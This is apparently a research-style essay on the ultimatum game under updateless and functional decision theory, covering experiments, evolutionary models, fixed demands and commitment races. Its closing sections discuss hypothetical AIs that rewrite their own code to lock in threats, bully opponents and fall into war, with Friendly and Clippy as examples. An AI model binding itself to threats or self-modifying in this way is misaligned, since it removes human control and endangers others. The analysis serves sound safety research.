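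Reasoning of this kind works better in games where everyone's position is the same. The LessWrong wiki's entry *acausal trade* describes a game that Douglas Hofstadter used to illustrate what he called superrationality. Twenty people who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, which is paid only if exactly one of them asks. If they all reason alike, each does best by asking with a probability of one in twenty. Someone then wins about 38% of the time, and each person's expected payoff is about $19 million. All twenty have the same options and the same chance of winning, so unlike the proposer and the responder, they don't need to agree on how to share anything.

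One reply in the discussion of *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* is that most people will have roughly similar commitments, and that an even split is a Schelling point, an option people settle on without communicating because it stands out. This is plausible for human players, who usually refuse very low offers. But it is a prediction about which players an agent is likely to meet, and it doesn't follow from UDT. An agent from a society where everyone regards 80/20 as the natural division could use the same reasoning to settle on 80/20.

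### One anonymous game

Halberstadt also argues that real people who refuse to settle for less than half do better than the economists' ideal agent, because they get $50 "every time". Another reader objected that there is no "every time", because the standard game happens once, between strangers, and no player has a reputation for turning down bad offers. The reader imagined people playing through Twitter accounts with nicknames that change after every game, each alone in a room where nobody will judge them, and asked whether they should still refuse one cent.

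The reply was that if people accepted one cent, proposers would offer one cent every time. This is a reason to care what proposers expect, even in a game that will never be repeated. A reputation lets people infer what you will do from your past behaviour, but someone who can infer it another way doesn't need to know your past.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, develops this comparison. In ordinary game theory, an agent gives something up in one round so that others will treat it better in later rounds. If the other player can partly see how the agent decides, what the agent is going to do in a round affects how the other player treats it in that same round. Topper describes this as an instantaneous reputational cost. He also calls it costless commitment, because an agent that follows FDT and faces an accurate predictor gets the benefits of a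 public promise without having to make one. As with the transparent boxes, the predictor needn't be close to perfect if the stakes are unequal enough.

Prediction therefore replaces reputation only when the responder is at least somewhat predictable. Topper argues that people are partly transparent to each other, since poker would involve little more than studying the cards if faces and mannerisms gave nothing away. But the reader's anonymous accounts hide faces as well as past behaviour. Yudkowsky's pairings require players who know each other's algorithms, and he grants that human subjects lack this knowledge and could be criticized for behaving as if they had it.

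When predictions are poor, a responder can't demand as much. Suppose half of all responders refuse anything below $9 and the other half accept anything. A proposer who can tell them apart with 80% accuracy judges a responder to be a refuser. Offering $9 leaves the proposer with $1. Offering $1 leaves the proposer with $9 if the responder accepts, which has a 20% chance, for an average of $1.80. So the proposer offers $1, and the refusers get nothing. The proposer would offer $9 only if more than eight-ninths sure that the responder would refuse $1, so the result in Yudkowsky's third pairing depends on very good predictions.

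If the refusers hold out for $8 instead, giving in leaves the proposer with $2, which is more than $1.80. Refusers then get $8 when the proposer recognizes them and nothing otherwise, for an average of $6.40. Responders who accept anything get $1 when the proposer recognizes them and $8 when the proposer mistakes them for refusers, for an average of $2.40. So refusing low offers can still be much better than accepting anything when one prediction in five is wrong, if the demand leaves the proposer enough to make giving in worthwhile.

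Topper found a similar limit in a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma in which agents received an imperfect signal of their opponent's type. When the signal was accurate about 65% of the time, FDT agents recognized each other well enough to cooperate and eventually took over the population. At 60% or below, they always defected, as CDT agents do, and spread no faster than CDT agents.

In the extreme case, the proposer knows nothing about the individual responder, as with the changing nicknames, but can still know what people in general are like. Suppose some responders refuse anything below $5 and the rest accept anything. Offering everyone $5 leaves the proposer with $5, while offering everyone $1 leaves $9 from each responder who accepts. The proposer offers $5 if refusers make up more than four-ninths of the population. Everyone then gets $5, including people who would have accepted $1.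 One refuser more or less makes no difference, so anyone can benefit from other people's refusals without ever refusing. A commenter on Halberstadt's post called this an "acausal tragedy of the commons" and compared it to overfishing.

An individual responder can't change what this proposer offers, just as an individual couldn't change the prediction of MacAskill's predictor, who knew only whether someone was Scottish. A responder whose decision is independent of everyone else's gains nothing by refusing and under UDT should take the cent, so the reader with the Twitter accounts is right about that person.

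The answer can change if many responders reason in the same way. Under UDT, an agent chooses an output wherever it occurs, so it has to consider what happens if all of these responders refuse together. Suppose that half of all responders reason alike, that the rest accept anything, and that proposers know how each group behaves. If the half that reason alike refuse anything below $5, proposers will offer $5, and each responder in that half will get $5 instead of the $1 they would get by accepting anything. But if only three in ten reason alike, proposers will offer $1 whether or not those responders would refuse it, so refusing costs each of them a dollar. A causal theorist would say that none of this matters to someone deciding alone in a room, since refusing a cent there won't cause anyone else to refuse one.

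Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to be known for refusing unfair offers want others to see that they are rational in the way LDT describes, not that they are usefully irrational. He adds that if refusing $1 were merely a useful tantrum, an agent might as easily throw one to get $9 as to get $5. But an updateless responder does hold out for $9 against a CDT proposer that can predict it. The theory gives a reason to refuse $1, but no reason to stop at demanding half unless it also explains how two updateless players would divide the money.

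## People who refuse low offers: experiments and evolutionary models

Real responders often refuse low offers from strangers who know nothing about them. The economist Werner Güth and two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, reported this in 1982 from the first ultimatum experiment. In many earlier bargaining experiments, people had negotiated face to face, so their looks or friendships could have affected the result. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall that Güth chose a very simple bargain, with one offer and one answer, to reduce such influences. The most common offer was half the money, and responders turned down some offers that would have left them better off.

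Later experiments have found similar results. According to Güth and Kocher, proposers offer 40–50% on average and responders almost always accept these offers, but acceptance drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20%. Oosterbeek and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2004 and found that the typical offer was about 40%, according to Wikipedia's article *Ultimatum game*. Yudkowsky gives one paper's acceptance rates for each offer out of $10, along with approximate rates for people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers.

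| Offer | All responders who accept | High scorers who accept | Proposer's average payoff against all responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | 99% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | 92% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | 51% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | 33% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | 26% | $1.80 |

A proposer who cares only about money should offer these responders $5, or perhaps $4. The $1 offer derived by backward induction earns the least. This makes it much easier to explain why 85% of proposers offer at least $4 than why responders refuse. High scorers accept slightly more often, but about three in four of them still turn down $1.

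Andersen and colleagues, in a study cited in the same article, found that responders refuse unfair offers less often as the stakes rise. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) reports that researchers still disagree about how much stakes matter. A decline would fit several explanations. Someone who dislikes unfairness may not dislike it enough to give up a month's wages. A UDT agent might also refuse less at high stakes if extra money is worth less to it the more it has. Suppose its utility is the logarithm of its total wealth, which starts at $1,000. Like the clerk, it needs about 20% of proposers to be responsive to refuse $1 in the hope of $5, but it needs about 61% to refuse $10,000 in the hope of $50,000.

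Some refusals are clearly not attempts to get more. CORE Econ reports that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly refused offers of more than half. They preferred getting nothing to a very unequal split, even one in their favour, or to a large gift they might struggle to return. People's idea of a fair share also depends on how they got their roles. When Güth and a colleague auctioned the two roles, people paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder, and proposers then offered about a third of the money instead of half.

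### When the proposer had nothing better to offer

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether responders care only about the final amounts. In their games, the proposer could offer $2 out of $10 or choose one alternative. Responders refused the $2 much more often if the alternative was an even split than if it was to offer nothing. A responder who cared only about the final amounts would treat the two cases alike, since accepting gives the proposer $8 and the responder $2 in both. Yudkowsky adds that people are far more likely to accept $2 if they know the experimenter didn't let the proposer offer more.

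UDT gives a similar answer. A proposer who can't offer more than $2 is a fixed offerer, so a responder should take the money. The same is true of a computer that picks offers without regard to who will receive them. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that responders refuse less often when they think they are playing against a computer. But a person who simply resents being treated badly would also accept low offers in both cases.

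Resentment may more directly explain the results of a survey by Voslinsky, Lahav and Azar (2021), in *Does a second offer that becomes irrelevant affect fairness perceptions*. In the survey, 203 students in Israel imagined a proposer who seals two different offers in envelopes. The responder picks one without looking, then sees both, but can accept only the one they picked. For most of the students, a more generous offer in the other envelope made the available offer more acceptable. It also made the proposer seem fairer, though the other offer had only a little over half as much effect on this as the available offer. The other offer can't change what the responder gets, but it is evidence of the proposer's intentions.

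One version of Falk's game, in which the proposer's alternative is to keep $2 and offer $8, is harder to reconcile with UDT. A policy of refusing $2 could therefore earn the responder $8 instead of $5, and the share of responsive proposers needed to justify it falls from two-fifths to one-quarter. If that share is the same in both games, UDT favours refusing more often when the alternative is $8, but people refuse less often.

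This may be because proposers are harder to persuade. A proposer who could keep $5 by offering an even split should do so if the chance that the responder will refuse $2 is above three in eight. A proposer who would keep only $2 by giving in should do so only if that chance is above three in four. If proposers can't predict individuals well, few of them will respond to a policy of refusing in the second game, and accepting the $2 may be the better policy.

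Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan, in *Ultimatum game: regret or fairness?*, offer another explanation, which doesn't require people to care about fairness. They treat refusing as a punishment meant to bring better offers in the long run. It can work only if the responder regrets losing the low offer less than the proposer regrets not making the better one. In the simplest version of their theory, regret is the average amount of money lost. Suppose the responder accepts the $2 with probability p. Refusing the rest of the time costs the responder 2(1 − p) dollars on average. If the alternative was an even split, the proposer loses 5 − 8p dollars on average by offering $2 instead, which is more than the responder loses when p is below one half. If the alternative was to keep only $2, the proposer loses 2 − 8p dollars, which is never more than the responder loses. So the responder has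 a reason to refuse in the first game but not in the second, which matches the experiments.

Under the regret theory, responders richer than the proposer should demand more, because they can better afford to refuse. Aleksanyan and his co-authors expect a rich person who cared about fairness to demand less, if anything, and suggest testing this. In their regret theory, as in UDT, the value of a refusal depends on how it would change the proposer's behaviour. But the theory relies on the long run, and doesn't explain how refusing could help someone who will never play again.

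### Refusals that cost the proposer nothing

In an impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, but the proposer keeps their share either way. Even a proposer who could predict refusals perfectly would therefore have no financial reason to offer more, so a UDT agent that cares only about money accepts any positive offer.

*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi and colleagues, 2009) found that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers in games where refusing forfeited only their own share, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version, where responders couldn't use a refusal to tell the proposer they were angry. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* objects that these responders may still have worried about their reputations, because the experiments didn't guarantee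 enough anonymity. Some people still refused in private when anonymity was stricter.

Yamagishi and colleagues see these refusals as evidence that emotions work as commitment devices, an idea the economist Robert Frank developed in the 1980s. An angry person refuses regardless of the immediate consequences, and over time becomes known as someone who reliably refuses. On this account, anger is a rather crude form of precommitment, because someone who got angry only when refusing could hurt the proposer would be equally protected from low offers in ultimatum games and would keep the money in impunity games.

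In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) found far fewer of these refusals. They ran ten sessions with 14 to 18 people each, half of them proposers and half responders. Everyone played 48 games with changing, anonymous partners. The proposer could offer an even split or keep 80%. Only the responder knew whether the current game was an ultimatum game or an impunity game, so proposers couldn't adjust their offers to the game. Proposers saw only their total points at the end, so responders couldn't use refusals to send a message or build a reputation.

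Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum games and 6.5% in the impunity games. Yet they reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity games. Facial sensors showed that unfair offers also made some responders frown, but frowning didn't predict refusal. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people refuse in order to punish the proposer or make the result more equal, and that anger alone rarely makes them refuse.

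It isn't clear why the two sets of results differ so much. Yamagishi and colleagues attributed the low refusal rates in an earlier impunity experiment to its instructions, which avoided the words "accept" and "reject". But Buskens and colleagues used those words and still found few refusals. They suspect the difference comes from the earlier methods, such as giving responders only unfair offers, which might make them doubt that a real person was making the offers. Their design is more convincing for comparing the two games. Still, some people in both studies gave up money without costing the proposer anything, and UDT can't explain that if they care only about money.

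The one-third who refused in the ultimatum games are also hard to explain as successful bargainers. At those refusal rates, a proposer who took 80% would get about 53% of the money on average in an ultimatum game and 80% in an impunity game. With both games equally likely, the proposer would average about 67%, compared with 50% from an even split. The even split would have been more profitable only if more than three-quarters of responders had refused unfair offers in the ultimatum games. A responder whose refusal was independent of everyone else's gained nothing by refusing.

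Refusing doesn't seem to be a sign of unusual kindness either. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, tested extraordinarily altruistic adults and found that they refused unfair offers no more often than other people. This counts against the idea that responders usually give up their money so that the proposer will treat someone else better. Responders may still refuse because they dislike being treated unfairly, which may be true of selfish people too.

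### Evolution without a reward for refusing

In a family of models that Akdeniz and van Veelen review, responders who refuse low offers persist even though natural selection, or people copying whoever does best, favors strategies that earn more. They persist because some mistakes lose more money than others. A responder who refuses €1 out of €10 loses €1, while a proposer who offers €1 to someone who would have accepted €2 but not €1 loses €8. Proposers therefore have a strong reason to offer a bit extra, and once they do, responders who would refuse €1 rarely have to. Mutation keeps producing new refusers, and selection removes them only slowly.

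Akdeniz and van Veelen show that a questionable assumption about mutation produces much of this effect. In a 2013 model by Rand and colleagues, each of 100 individuals has a standard offer and a minimum acceptable offer, each a share of the money from 0 to 1. A mutation replaces the old value with a random number from 0 to 1, and these numbers average one half. If selection has pushed the minimum close to zero, nearly every mutation raises it. When Akdeniz and van Veelen instead let a mutation change the old value by at most 0.1 in either direction, average offers and minimums fell substantially.

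Even with the better assumption, these models get the distribution wrong. In them, a lower minimum is always an advantage, so zero should be the most common minimum and higher ones should be steadily rarer. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight studies in which people stated their minimum, or answered every possible offer, before learning their actual offer. More people had minimums between a quarter and a half of the money than below a quarter.

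The same data count against the idea that responders want only money and sometimes make mistakes. A standard model of such mistakes gives the probability of accepting a share x as:

P(accept x) = e^(λx) / (e^(λx) + 1)

Here λ measures how reliably people choose what earns them more. At x = 0, accepting and refusing pay the same, so the probability of accepting is one half. For any positive share it is higher. In eleven studies of responses to actual offers, people accepted offers of zero significantly less than half the time, and refused some low positive offers more often than they accepted them. No value of λ can produce these results, so something other than money must make refusing attractive or accepting unattractive.

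### Refusers whom proposers can recognize

Refusing low offers can evolve if it sometimes brings better offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen build on a model published in 2000 by Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund, in which proposers sometimes learn what a responder has accepted before. In their version, each individual inherits three traits: a standard offer, a minimum acceptable offer, and the highest minimum it will match as a proposer. With probability s, the proposer sees the responder's minimum and can match it. Otherwise, it makes its standard offer. Individuals who earn more are more likely to have offspring, which inherit their traits with occasional small mutations.

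The value of s needn't be large. Suppose, for example, that the standard offer is $3 out of $10, proposers match any minimum they see, and s is 0.3.

- A responder who would accept $1 gets $1 when the proposer sees this and $3 otherwise, which averages $2.40.
- One who refuses anything below $3 always gets $3.
- One who refuses anything below $5 gets $5 when the proposer sees this and nothing otherwise, which averages $1.50.

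The responder who refuses anything below $3 never loses money by refusing, because proposers offer $3 even when they can't see the responder's minimum. Raising one's minimum to the usual offer is therefore an advantage whenever s is above zero. Demanding $5 is riskier, and is worthwhile only if s is above 0.6. The calculation is the same as the clerk's, with $3 in place of $1.

In the full simulations, offers vary and mutations keep producing unusual responders, so even a responder with a modest minimum occasionally refuses an offer and gets nothing. As s rises, the benefits of having a visible minimum increasingly outweigh these losses, and the average minimum goes up. Standard offers rise too, because a proposer who can't see the minimum still risks a refusal, so even responders whose minimums are hidden get better offers. There is no sharp threshold of s at which refusing starts to evolve.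 When s is 1, the proposer's usual advantage disappears completely, because every responder can make a visible demand and the proposer does best by meeting it.

Akdeniz and van Veelen don't explain where s comes from. They point out that responders with high minimums want proposers to know them, while responders with low minimums would rather hide theirs, so the ability to read people should evolve too. They also cite experimental evidence from 2018 that people can predict refusals with some success from cues about a person, even without knowing the person's reputation. This makes the model plausible for people who meet face to face. In an anonymous laboratory, s should be close to zero, so the model can explain refusals there only as the result of tendencies that evolved elsewhere.

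### An evolutionary simulation of FDT

Topper also had decision theories compete directly, but in other games. In his prisoner's dilemma, each player got 7 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. He started with 10,000 agents, divided equally among those that followed FDT, those that always cooperated, and those that always defected, as CDT recommends. Signals about an opponent's type were right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation, they averaged 6.8 points, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

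Each generation played 100 rounds. The program then copied 1% of the agents, with high scorers more likely to be chosen, removed another 1%, with low scorers more likely to be chosen, and gave 0.1% a random new type. FDT agents took over, even when defectors initially outnumbered them by about nine to one. In that case the takeover took longer and depended on mutation, because the proportions hardly changed without new FDT agents.

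The transparent Newcomb problem is the closest of Topper's games to refusing a small payoff. The large prize was $10,000, the small one was $1,000, and the predictor was right 99% of the time. FDT agents left the $1,000 beside the full box and averaged $9,910 a round, while CDT agents took it and averaged $1,100. Starting from equal shares of a population of 3,000 agents, FDT came to dominate within 100 generations. Topper also ran six simulations with random prizes and accuracies. FDT quickly took over in three of them, where the predictors were right at least 68.9% of the time.

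Topper presents these results as an empirical way to settle an argument about rationality. They show that agents who give up the $1,000 can spread when predictors reward them for it. But the simulation measures average earnings, which were never in dispute, and it can't distinguish FDT from other ways of producing the same behaviour, such as a fixed habit of leaving the $1,000.

### Policies, preferences and habits

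Yudkowsky thinks people in ultimatum experiments behave suggestively like algorithms that know other algorithms are reasoning about them. Since people don't know each other's algorithms, he suggests that they may have a good sense of the kinds of people they are likely to meet, or an instinct that evolved among people who could partly predict each other. The second suggestion fits Akdeniz and van Veelen's model well. It also explains why people are more willing to accept low offers from computers and from proposers who had no better offer to make. But it doesn't by itself explain why some people refuse offers in private impunity games, or refuse more than half the money.

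A preference for fair treatment explains more of the evidence, provided that people care about the other person's intentions as well as the final amounts. This needn't conflict with the evolutionary explanation, which is about how people came to have such preferences. Someone can refuse $1 because they want to punish the proposer, and have that desire because it got their ancestors better offers.

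People may also refuse low offers out of a habit formed in everyday life, where they usually meet again. Akdeniz and van Veelen criticize one version of this idea, in which people dislike inequality because that dislike was useful in other games. Most models of those games produce altruism or spite instead, and a general dislike of inequality shouldn't depend on who made the offer or what else they could have offered. These are good objections to that version, but they don't exclude a habit of standing up to people who could have treated us better. Such a habit would help in repeated dealings and would make the same exceptions for computers and for proposers whose choices were restricted. Buskens and colleagues told their participants that refusing couldn't build a reputation, but people may keep a habit even after an experimenter explains that it won't work.

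None of this evidence determines whether refusing is rational, because experimenters record payoffs, while the theories concern utility. A responder who would rather see both players get nothing than let the proposer keep $9 should refuse $1 even under CDT, just as a proud enough victim should refuse a blackmailer. These experiments haven't isolated the kind of responder relevant to the dispute between CDT and UDT, one who cares only about the money and refuses because a policy of refusing earns more.

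An experiment could get closer by varying what proposers know. Suppose some proposers see how a responder answered earlier offers, others see nothing, and each responder knows which kind they face. A responder who only wants to punish unfairness has no reason to treat the same low offer differently in the two cases, but one who follows the more profitable policy has more reason to refuse when the proposer has seen their record. The experimenter would also have to hide the new answer from later proposers. Otherwise, refusing could earn better offers in later rounds, and CDT would recommend it too.

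## An offerer who has already committed: fixed demands and commitment races

An updateless responder can get $9 out of $10 from a proposer who predicts its policy and adjusts to it, but not from one whose demand is fixed at $9. The LessWrong post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* illustrates this with a symmetrical version of the ultimatum game. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise neither gets anything. One of the players is a rock with "$9" painted on it, so it always demands $9.

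A UDT agent facing the rock names $1 because its policy has no effect on the paint. In every world of its prior, naming $1 earns $1 and naming more earns nothing. The same goes for the 5%-Bot from the discussion of Halberstadt's post, which offers everyone 5%. So being updateless doesn't by itself lead an agent to refuse. Yudkowsky compares such cases to farming, where nobody should turn down a field because its harvest is unfairly small.

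*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* goes further and argues that no agent does best in every game. If an agent X always names $1 against the rock, then the rock earns $9 in a game against X, while a copy of X in the rock's place would average at most $5, by symmetry. If X sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, X averages less than $1, and a rock marked "$1" would have done better in X's place.

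One reader objected that this game is unfair. An LDT agent gives in to a natural rock but not to a person who decides to imitate one, so the result depends on how a player arrived at its number as well as on the number itself. The post's author replied that if a game against an LDT agent is unfair, then LDT agents are unfair too, and compared the objection to naming a hare as the best racer in a race for tortoises. The proof is sound, and it applies to CDT as much as to UDT. It is a problem for anyone who defends a decision theory only by how much its followers earn, because no theory's followers earn the most in every game. But it gives nobody a reason to become a rock, since two rocks marked "$9" get nothing when they play each other.

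### Who put the rock there?

The case is different if someone has placed the rock on the table to extract $9. Another reader argued that the agent is then playing against whoever placed it. A company does something similar when it gives its customer service staff no power to grant refunds. The company can still respond to the customer's policy even though the person on the phone can't.

Suppose a UDT agent can't tell where a rock came from. Some rocks are natural, and people leave the others when they predict that the agent will give in to a rock. If they predict that it will refuse, they come in person and name $5 instead. The sums are the same as the clerk's, so refusing is better if people make up more than a fifth of the opponents in the agent's prior.

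With 900 natural rocks and 100 people, the agent gives in and the people's tactic works, but with 300 people the agent refuses. Hiding behind a rock therefore works only while few people do it. A commenter on a later post made the general point that if most rocks are the remains of unfair decision makers who have concealed their origins, other players will suspect every rock and refuse them all.

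An agent that could recognize the natural rocks would do better than with either policy. It would take $1 from each natural rock and refuse the others, earning $1,400 when there are 100 people, compared with $1,000 for always giving in. So people have a reason to make their rocks look natural, and the agent has a reason to inspect them. If a refuser can't tell the rocks apart and everyone predicts its policy correctly, it will meet only natural rocks and, like the clerk, lose a dollar with each refusal.

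### The weaker player who writes 9

A person can reason their way into acting like the rock. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't really know how UDT works, but has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor. The human therefore writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1.

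The agent runs its simulation and finds that the human writes 9. Writing 0 would earn the agent nothing, writing 1 would earn it $1, and writing any higher number would take the total above 10. So it writes 1, and the human gets $9. Soares and Fallenstein find this uncomfortable, because the agent loses out by being the better predictor.

Unlike the rock, the human is a responsive offerer. They wrote 9 only because the agent was going to give in, and would have written 5 against an agent sure to write 5. The agent mistakenly treats them as a fixed offerer because of a gap in UDT as Dai first stated it. When the agent ranks policies, it ignores what it has observed but not what it has *calculated*, so once it has worked out that the human writes 9, it treats the 9 as fixed.

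The name "agent simulates predictor" usually refers to Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out that the agent will calculate the prediction and then take both boxes, since doing so gains an extra $1,000 whatever the prediction was. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

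The agent doesn't always fail in this way. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes Slepnev's formal model, in which one side has more computing power and the other has axioms strong enough to prove that the first side's axioms are sound. A UDT agent that searches for proofs takes one box for the right reasons in one of the two cases and both boxes in the other.

An obvious remedy is for the agent to choose its policy before it simulates anyone. Dai sketched a version of the theory, UDT2, in which the agent chooses both what program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so, though he wasn't very happy with it. An agent that stops thinking early enough can refuse the human's demand for 9. But it must then choose its policy before it has worked out everything it would like to know, and its opponents can stop early too.

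### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this pressure to stop thinking could end in disaster. He uses "consequentialists" to mean agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless giving in would hurt their reputation too much.

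When two such agents meet, whichever commits first can largely control the other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash. Which agent counts as first depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not necessarily on which chooses earlier. An agent that commits before learning of the other's commitment can't be swayed by it, and may sway the other instead.

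Kokotajlo thinks becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so these agents have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible. Both would benefit from first learning more about the world and each other. But each does better individually by committing sooner, so they may commit before they have thought it through.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a reasonable bargain, but they can give different splits. Suppose the AIs are dividing $10 and the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, so each gets $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky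 solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have got, so the first gets $6.67 and the second $3.33. If the first AI insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and the second on its Nash share, they need $11.67 between them. In the example, the AIs meet years later and end up locked into all-out war.

Kokotajlo thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing this outcome, though he doesn't claim it is the likely one. People rarely ruin each other in this way, but they also find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI could do so by changing its code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't commit to it. Kokotajlo himself resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything then.

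### Would sensible agents race?

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who will "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. If someone demands $6 out of $10 and he considers $5 fair, he accepts with a probability just low enough that demanding $6 earns no more on average than demanding $5. Committing earlier wouldn't help the other player, because Yudkowsky responds to the size of the demand, not its timing. He had developed TDT because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who know each other well must defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and he recommends the same doubt about commitment races. He finds it especially implausible that the player with less computing power should do better.

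Kokotajlo largely agreed. An agent that reasons like this isn't a consequentialist in his sense, because it cares how a demand arose. He worries that people may build AIs that follow CDT or textbook game theory, or that an AI may pick up such ideas early and get caught in a commitment race before it can improve on them. He also thinks the incentive to bully weakens as more agents have defences against it, since bullying them only starts fights. He expects advanced AIs to handle these situations better than people do, though not confidently enough to stop working on the problem.

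Dai was less sure that a solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky accepted this. He had described properties he thought a solution must have, but he couldn't derive one from first principles. His reply is therefore a good reason to doubt that races are inevitable, but it doesn't fill the gap in UDT.

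### How the result depends on the prior

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that being updateless moves the problem into the agent's prior. Yudkowsky pointed out to him that an updateless agent doesn't have to avoid information, since it decides in advance which of its later actions will depend on what it learns. Soto agreed, but said that agents can go wrong in making this decision. Letting an action depend on the other player's behaviour helps the agent respond well to some opponents but lets others exploit it. No rule for choosing between these risks works for every prior.

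A simple game shows how much the prior matters. Suppose an agent must choose between two policies for dividing $10. It can insist on $9 whatever the other player does. Or it can adapt, which means accepting $1 from a player who insists and splitting evenly with one who also adapts. Let p be its prior probability that the other player adapts, whatever policy the agent itself has. The expected payoffs are:

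Insist: 9p

Adapt: 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Insisting is better when p is above 0.2. If two UDT agents each put p at 0.5, both insist, expecting $4.50, and both get nothing. If each puts p at 0.1, both adapt and get $5 each. If one puts it at 0.5 and the other at 0.1, the first gets $9 and the second gets $1. All of these agents follow UDT correctly.

The result changes if the agent thinks the other player may be reasoning exactly as it does. Suppose there is a probability c that the other player will make the same choice for the same reasons, and that otherwise p is 0.5. Insisting is worth 4.5 × (1 − c) and adapting is worth 5c + 3 × (1 − c), so adapting is better when c is above about 23%. That threshold is fairly low, but whether c exceeds it also depends on the agent's prior, and an agent that expects most opponents to be unlike itself will go on insisting.

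In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that agents can count on reasoning alike. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. An agent may also have to bargain over something important long before it is clever enough to have converged on the same methods as everyone else.

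DiGiovanni argues more generally that no policy guarantees how the other side will respond. For example, an agent could demand a fair share and refuse unfair offers in proportion to how unfair they are. This works if everyone does it, or if the other player learns the agent's policy and picks the best response to it. But the agent doesn't pick the best response to the other player's policy, because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the other player may hold back for the same reason. If two updateless agents each refuse to let the other's demand affect their own, they are back in a game of Chicken in which both must choose at once.

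The same difficulty affects a more elaborate proposal of Yudkowsky's. Two agents who disagree about what is fair could take turns making concessions. Each concession would leave both slightly worse off, and the one who made it would lose more. For example, an agent might start from an outcome worth 100 to each side, then suggest one worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other, then one worth 96 and 98. The agents would lose some value but would usually agree without a fight, and neither would gain by starting from a greedier idea of fairness.

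DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and one called Clippy, which doesn't. If Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down to avoid a war, Clippy may refuse to take part, because taking part would leave Friendly with little to lose from disagreement and encourage it to demand more. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but the promise is about what it would have demanded in different circumstances, which is hard for anyone to check. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident, and expects extreme demands to be uncommon because fewer agents will accept them. The claim is only that nobody can rule them out by choosing a better decision theory.

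### Thinking first and looking later

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that very capable agents, such as an artificial superintelligence (ASI), would escape commitment races. According to the post, they don't need to hurry. An agent needs to commit before it simulates the other side and reads their commitment, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for anyone else to simulate. Neither deadline is close, so the agent can think for as long as it likes about what to demand, commit, and only then look at the other side.

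Two agents that do this might still ask for slightly too much between them, so the post adds a rule to keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster. Suppose both ask for 51% of a pie. Each has committed to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If x is the share each ends up with, then:

x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x)

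This gives x = 47. Each side loses three points compared with an even split, and neither gains by having asked for more. Without the second part of the rule, an agent could ask for 70% at no risk. The agent would get 70% if the other side turned out to want only 30%, and would still keep 49% if not.

The post argued that someone who turns themselves into a rock poses no threat here, because a deliberately made rock has a maker, and the others will deal with the maker. Real agents also have to choose what kind of rock to become before they know what the others have become.

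The author soon lost confidence in the solution. On 13 April they gave it a 75% chance of working, because an agent might imagine the other side accurately by accident. By 16 April they had found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to any rock whose maker committed before realizing that the agent would make this exception. The exception saves the agent from some harmful fights, and it doesn't encourage anyone to become a rock, since it excludes anyone it might have encouraged.

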